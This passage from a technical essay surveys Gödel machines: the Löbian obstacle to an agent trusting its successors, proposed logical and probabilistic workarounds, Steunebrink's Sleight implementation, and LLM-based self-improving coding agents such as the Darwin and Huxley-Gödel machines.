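*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents in which each can quit, continue to the next agent or explode. Löb's theorem can give an agent the trust in its successors that it needs to continue, in the same way, through a proof that makes itself true. But the argument fails if the agent has to consider exploding before it has correctly worked out what continuing would lead to. This trust therefore depends on the order in which an agent considers its options, which makes it a poor basis for irreversible rewrites.

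*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead replaces the logic of provability with logics of belief that avoid the obstacle. These logics are meant for agents that reason about the outside world more as people do. It is unclear how they would help a Gödel machine, because the machine acts on what its searcher proves, and Löb's theorem applies to those proofs whatever logic describes the machine's beliefs.

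### A ladder of theories

The obstacle arises when an agent has to trust proofs in the same theory it uses, but it doesn't prevent the agent from trusting proofs in a weaker theory. The simplest partial solution, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, starts with $T_0$ = ZFC. $T_1$ is $T_0$ with added axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ adds the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites the agent reaches $T_0$ and can't justify any more in this way.

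Pudlák's results show how much the extra axioms help. If a theory is strengthened with the axiom that the original theory is consistent, it can prove that the original has no proof of a contradiction within a million symbols, and the length of this new proof depends only on the number of digits in a million. The stronger theory has no comparably short proof of the same claim about itself.

Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory, but running out of rewrites seems avoidable for a machine with a limited lifetime. A machine that will run for at most $10^{20}$ cycles can't make more than $10^{20}$ rewrites, so its designer could start it at $T_N$ with $N = 10^{20}$, which takes only 21 digits to write. The more serious difficulty is that the old program would keep using $T_N$ if the machine didn't switch, and $T_N$ can't prove its own consistency. The machine therefore still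 couldn't rule out that keeping the old program would lead to a contradiction that happened to benefit it.

The designer might deal with this by having the theory weaken over time whether or not the machine rewrites itself. For example, a proof technique that starts at cycle $t$ could use $T_{N-t}$. Later proofs would then use weaker theories in both futures the machine compares. In principle, this removes both objections Fallenstein and Soares raise, but the machine would still have to work out what its later searches are likely to find. The designer would also have to supply all the trust in advance. For a Gödel machine, the weakest theory would be its own axioms about hardware and environment, and if one of them were false, the added axioms could be false as well.

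A 2013 result by Fallenstein removes the limit on the number of rewrites. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories $T_n$, each of which proves that certain theorems of the next are true. The agent moves from $T_n$ to $T_{n+1}$ and never runs out of theories. The theorems must have the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(k, \ell)$", where a computer can check $\psi$ for any given numbers. An example is "for every time $\ell$, the machine has not destroyed the world by $\ell$".

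Fallenstein and Soares show how to rewrite a comparison of two infinite sums of future rewards as a statement of that form, provided that later rewards count for less and all the numbers are computable. The new statement is that, for every pair of times, the suggested action's reward up to the first time, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least the default action's reward up to the second. Checking each pair takes only a finite calculation.

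The restriction on the form also gives some protection against the procrastination paradox. "The button will be pressed at some time" is a claim that a suitable time exists, not a claim about every time, so the agent can't accept it just because its successor asserts it. Fallenstein and Soares still found it difficult to extend their methods to Gödel machines, and regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

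### Probability instead of proof

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need to prove that its successor is always right. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to get around the Löbian obstacle, and it turned out to be vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Moser and colleagues prove a related limit on self-improvement. Letting a procedure flip coins, and make the wrong decision up to a third of the time, doesn't help it judge improvements in general, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority decision.

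Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned anything about their situation. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its reward depends only on its behavior and not on how it reaches its decisions. The agent in their proof chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Choosing every response in advance is unrealistic for a powerful agent, and it leaves out the central problem, which is how to trust a successor whose choices the agent can't predict.

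Their second version chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too. To prove that the agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such cases don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their theorems also address a different problem from the Gödel machine's. They give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, while a Gödel machine with a slow proof searcher has a good reason to change and needs to prove it.

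## What has been built and how it counts its own computing time

The Löbian obstacle limits what a Gödel machine could prove about its successors, but anyone who tried to build one would first face more ordinary problems. The machine must be able to read and change its own program while it runs, and it must keep track of how much computing time it uses. In his lecture, Schmidhuber says that any ordinary computer could become a Gödel machine if someone loaded the right software, written for that particular computer.

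Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on this software at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA and published designs in 2011 and 2012. *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) is the more detailed account.

### Counting instructions

The 2003 utility adds up rewards cycle by cycle, while the 2012 design does so instruction by instruction, using a data structure called a continuation, which lists what a program still has to do. A continuation might read "run A, then run B, and if B returns true run C, otherwise run D". The machine leaves C and D unexpanded because which of them runs depends on what B returns.

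In slightly simplified notation, the utility of continuation $c$ in state $s$ is

$$u(s,c) = E_{env}\big[\,r(s,env) + E_{(s',c')}[\,u(s',c')\,]\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $(s',c')$ is the state and continuation after the next instruction. The outer average is over the environments the machine treats as possible, and the inner one is over the possible results of the instruction. The formula can therefore represent an instruction that sometimes fails, which the 2009 pointer axiom cannot. The machine's life ends when it has nothing left to execute.

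The target theorem changes too:

$$u(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{run switchprog}\}) > u(s, \{\text{run the scheduler}\})$$

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so running it means continuing as before. Both sides start from the same state and differ only in what runs next. The design has no switchbit to replace, so it avoids the gap in the published check() routine.

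Every instruction of the proof search is a step in the continuation, so the utility takes the search into account. But the waiting routine reads an ordinary clock, so the axioms would still have to relate instructions to clock time. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber report that one step of their interpreter, the program that carries out the machine's instructions, takes about 20 nanoseconds on an average PC from 2009. At that speed, the agent with the empty fridge would have 90 billion steps between 8 pm and 8.30. Exact timing axioms would be hard to write for such a system, because the 20-nanosecond figure is approximate and the design doesn't specify when the system reclaims unused memory, which can pause everything else.

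The searcher could derive target theorems from axioms, as in 2003. It could also copy the current state and run both continuations on the copy until one turns out better or time $t$ arrives. Simulating the rest of the machine's run would take longer than the run itself, so the second method can work only where something settles the comparison early, such as a limit on how much reward either continuation could still collect.

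### Sleight

Steunebrink built a programming system called Sleight as a platform for a Gödel machine and described it in MIRI's 2013 interview. It translates programs written in Scheme into code for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. Code running on Sleight can inspect and change the virtual machine's registers, including its list of pending calls and the values of all variables. Since Sleight stores code in variables too, a program can edit its own source while it runs. The scheduler can run the solver and the searcher as separate processes, each able to modify the other. A process can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

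Steunebrink also wanted the machine to choose when to inspect itself. He contrasts Sleight with a machine that works all day and can make any change to its registers, but only at 2 am. Sleight divides its work into tiny steps and allows an interruption between any two. On a desktop, each step takes 20 nanoseconds, so Sleight has about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself. It could complete far fewer inspections than that, because each one takes many steps.

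The 2012 design has 21 basic functions, such as adding two numbers or taking the first element of a pair, which programs can use but not rewrite. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argue that self-modification must have a limit, since no program can change its processor's instruction set. This limit is an advantage for a Gödel machine, because the fixed functions can serve as the transition function $F$.

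These designs included parts of all six classes of axiom, but mostly as formulas on paper rather than statements a searcher could use.

| Class | What the designs supplied |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Equations for the interpreter's basic functions, but none for the chip underneath |
| Reward | A reward term in the utility, but no costs for particular instructions |
| Environment | A set of possible environments with probabilities, for the designer to fill in |
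| Uncertainty | Expected values, but no formal rules for reasoning about them |
| Initial state | Full access to the program's own code |
| Utility | The formula above, with a target theorem to match |

In 2013 Steunebrink was still trying to encode Sleight's semantics, the rules for what each instruction does, in a program that Sleight itself could run. Without these rules, the machine could inspect all of its code but not prove what the code would do. The rules are short, but they have to be exactly right. In the 2012 design, for example, adding two numbers returns an error if there is no free memory to store the sum, so an axiom that adding 2 and 3 always gives 5 would be false on that machine. Steunebrink considered his rules extremely simple but named Löb's theorem as a possible further hurdle.

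Nobody appears to have published a complete proof-based Gödel machine by December 2026. Steunebrink himself doubted that one could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait, and he also worked on systems that would grow while people taught and corrected them. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe his later system Holon, which reasons about how a whole's properties depend on those of its parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) suggests that a Gödel machine was not feasible before powerful language-model agents existed, but the best-known systems of that kind no longer require a proof.

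### Rewrites that pass a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to write and edit software, including its own code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few modified copies. The chosen agent reads the logs of its past tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of itself. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks.

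The Darwin system adds a new agent to its archive if the agent runs and can still edit code. The agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent, and two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that it would lead to a larger gain later. The Darwin system keeps weaker agents without such a proof, in case they lead to better ones.

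In 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python problems in existing code repositories. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search, compared with 14% for the original agent. On the full benchmark, the figures were 30.7% and 14.2%, so part of the gain on the 50 tasks came from choosing the agent that happened to do best on them. Much of the improvement carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search hadn't used, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

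The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent. To save money, Zhang, Hu and colleagues test each agent on 10 tasks, go on to 50 more if it can still edit code, and reserve a 200-task test for the strongest candidates. People chose this sensible testing plan in advance, and the agents can't change it. Neither testing time nor its cost counts against an agent's score. If the machine had a deadline in a week, nothing in its rules would make it stop exploring sooner.

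### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, first appeared in October 2025. It estimates an agent's potential to improve itself from the test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent that is good at programming tasks may still be bad at improving itself. Suppose an agent passes 3 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 6 of 10 and 9 of 20. The clade has passed 18 of 40, so the agent's estimated potential is 45%, although its own score is 30%.

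The system chooses which agent will modify itself next by drawing a random number for each agent from a distribution around its clade's success rate and picking the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there have been few tests, so agents with little test data can still be chosen. It narrows as the budget runs out because each test result is given more weight, reaching ten times its starting weight when a tenth of the budget is left. Another rule decides whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. Its target is about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

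Computing use affects this choice more directly than in the Darwin system, because the choice depends on how much budget remains. But the 800-test budget in the main comparison counts tests, so a one-minute test uses as much of it as a one-hour test. Running time also distorts the evidence. Many tests run in parallel, and the easy ones tend to finish first, so an agent with few results looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then do much worse. They report that the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

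Their system started from an agent that solved 40% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and reached 56.7%, a lead of two tasks over the Darwin system, which reached 53.3% under the same conditions. The reduction in computing time is more impressive, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, and much of it probably comes from running the tests in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved one more task than the leading human-designed agent, with the same language model, on 207 tasks from another benchmark that the search hadn't used.

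### A theorem with free proofs

Wang and colleagues also formally claim that their system approximates a Gödel machine. They imagine an oracle that gives an agent's true potential, meaning the expected performance of the best agent its clade will contain when the budget runs out. According to their theorem, access to this oracle would be enough, under certain assumptions, to implement a Gödel machine.

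In the proof, the simplified Gödel machine has a parent and a child at each step, and must choose which makes the next modification. If, according to the oracle, continuing from the parent will end with an agent that solves 55% of the tasks, and continuing from the child with one that solves 60%, the machine accepts the child. A Gödel machine that could prove every true comparison of this kind would make the same choice.

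The result depends mostly on its assumptions. Only the final agent's performance counts, so the machine can't lose reward along the way. Tests are repeatable because the designers can reset the environment after each one. The axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function. Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget, and proofs use none of it.

If proof search uses none of the machine's time, the problem that led Schmidhuber to put the search inside the machine's lifetime disappears. Under this assumption, the toy machine would by definition lose nothing by giving cycles to its searcher. Wang and colleagues explain that the original machine must show that an improvement is still worthwhile after the time spent finding the proof, and that their setting removes this requirement.

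The system also has no oracle, so it uses an estimate instead. The oracle's value depends on the best future descendant, whereas the estimate averages the test results of existing descendants. For an agent without children, the estimate is its own score. The theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can be from the true value, so only experiments can justify calling it an approximation.

That evidence is moderately good. On the 60-task sample, the clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the success of an agent's best descendant, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin system's scores. Those figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, they are 0.51 and 0.41, a much smaller difference. On Polyglot, the clade estimate has a much higher correlation either way. The news site The Decoder called the system a step toward a true Gödel machine but not yet one,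 which seems right.

Other systems relax the proof requirement in different ways. The Statistical Gödel Machines of Wu, Yin and colleagues limit mistakes rather than computing time. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on coding agents with what it calls "comparative evolution". *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Darwin system as the first practical Gödel machine built on a foundation model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) more accurately says only that this line of work is inspired by the Gödel machine.

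### If proofs are no longer too hard

The usual reason for giving up proof, that automated proof is too hard, is much less convincing than it was. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

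A Gödel machine could use a model of this kind as its first proof searcher. In the earlier example, BIOPS needed about three million years to find a 20-instruction technique with a probability of $10^{-20}$. If a trained model proposed that technique about once in a thousand attempts, the search would no longer be hopeless, even though each attempt would take far more computing time than a step of BIOPS and the machine would have to count that time.

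AI could probably also help finish Steunebrink's work, which involves stating exactly what 21 basic functions do and proving properties of programs built from them. AI systems already do similar work in Lean. The result would describe only the virtual machine, so someone would still have to establish that the chip running it behaves as the description requires.

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its axioms, just as the Gödel machine's rules of proof do. If an axiom about the hardware is false, a flawless proof of 17 million lines can still lead to a harmful rewrite. Mathematicians had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis and accepted axioms to prove it from, but nobody has anything comparable for most environments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether this seemingly useful change helps depends on how the language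 model was trained and what tasks it gets, and the tool may only confuse the agent. A better prover can't settle this unless somebody first supplies true axioms about the model and the tasks.

A powerful searcher also makes target theorems harder to prove in one respect, because the machine has to compare a rewrite with everything its searcher would otherwise find. The simple schedule of BIOPS lets the machine rule out some discoveries. A large neural network has no such schedule and is more likely to find something better soon. The machine could still use arguments like the one about the lever, but for closer comparisons it would have to prove limits on what the network might discover next.
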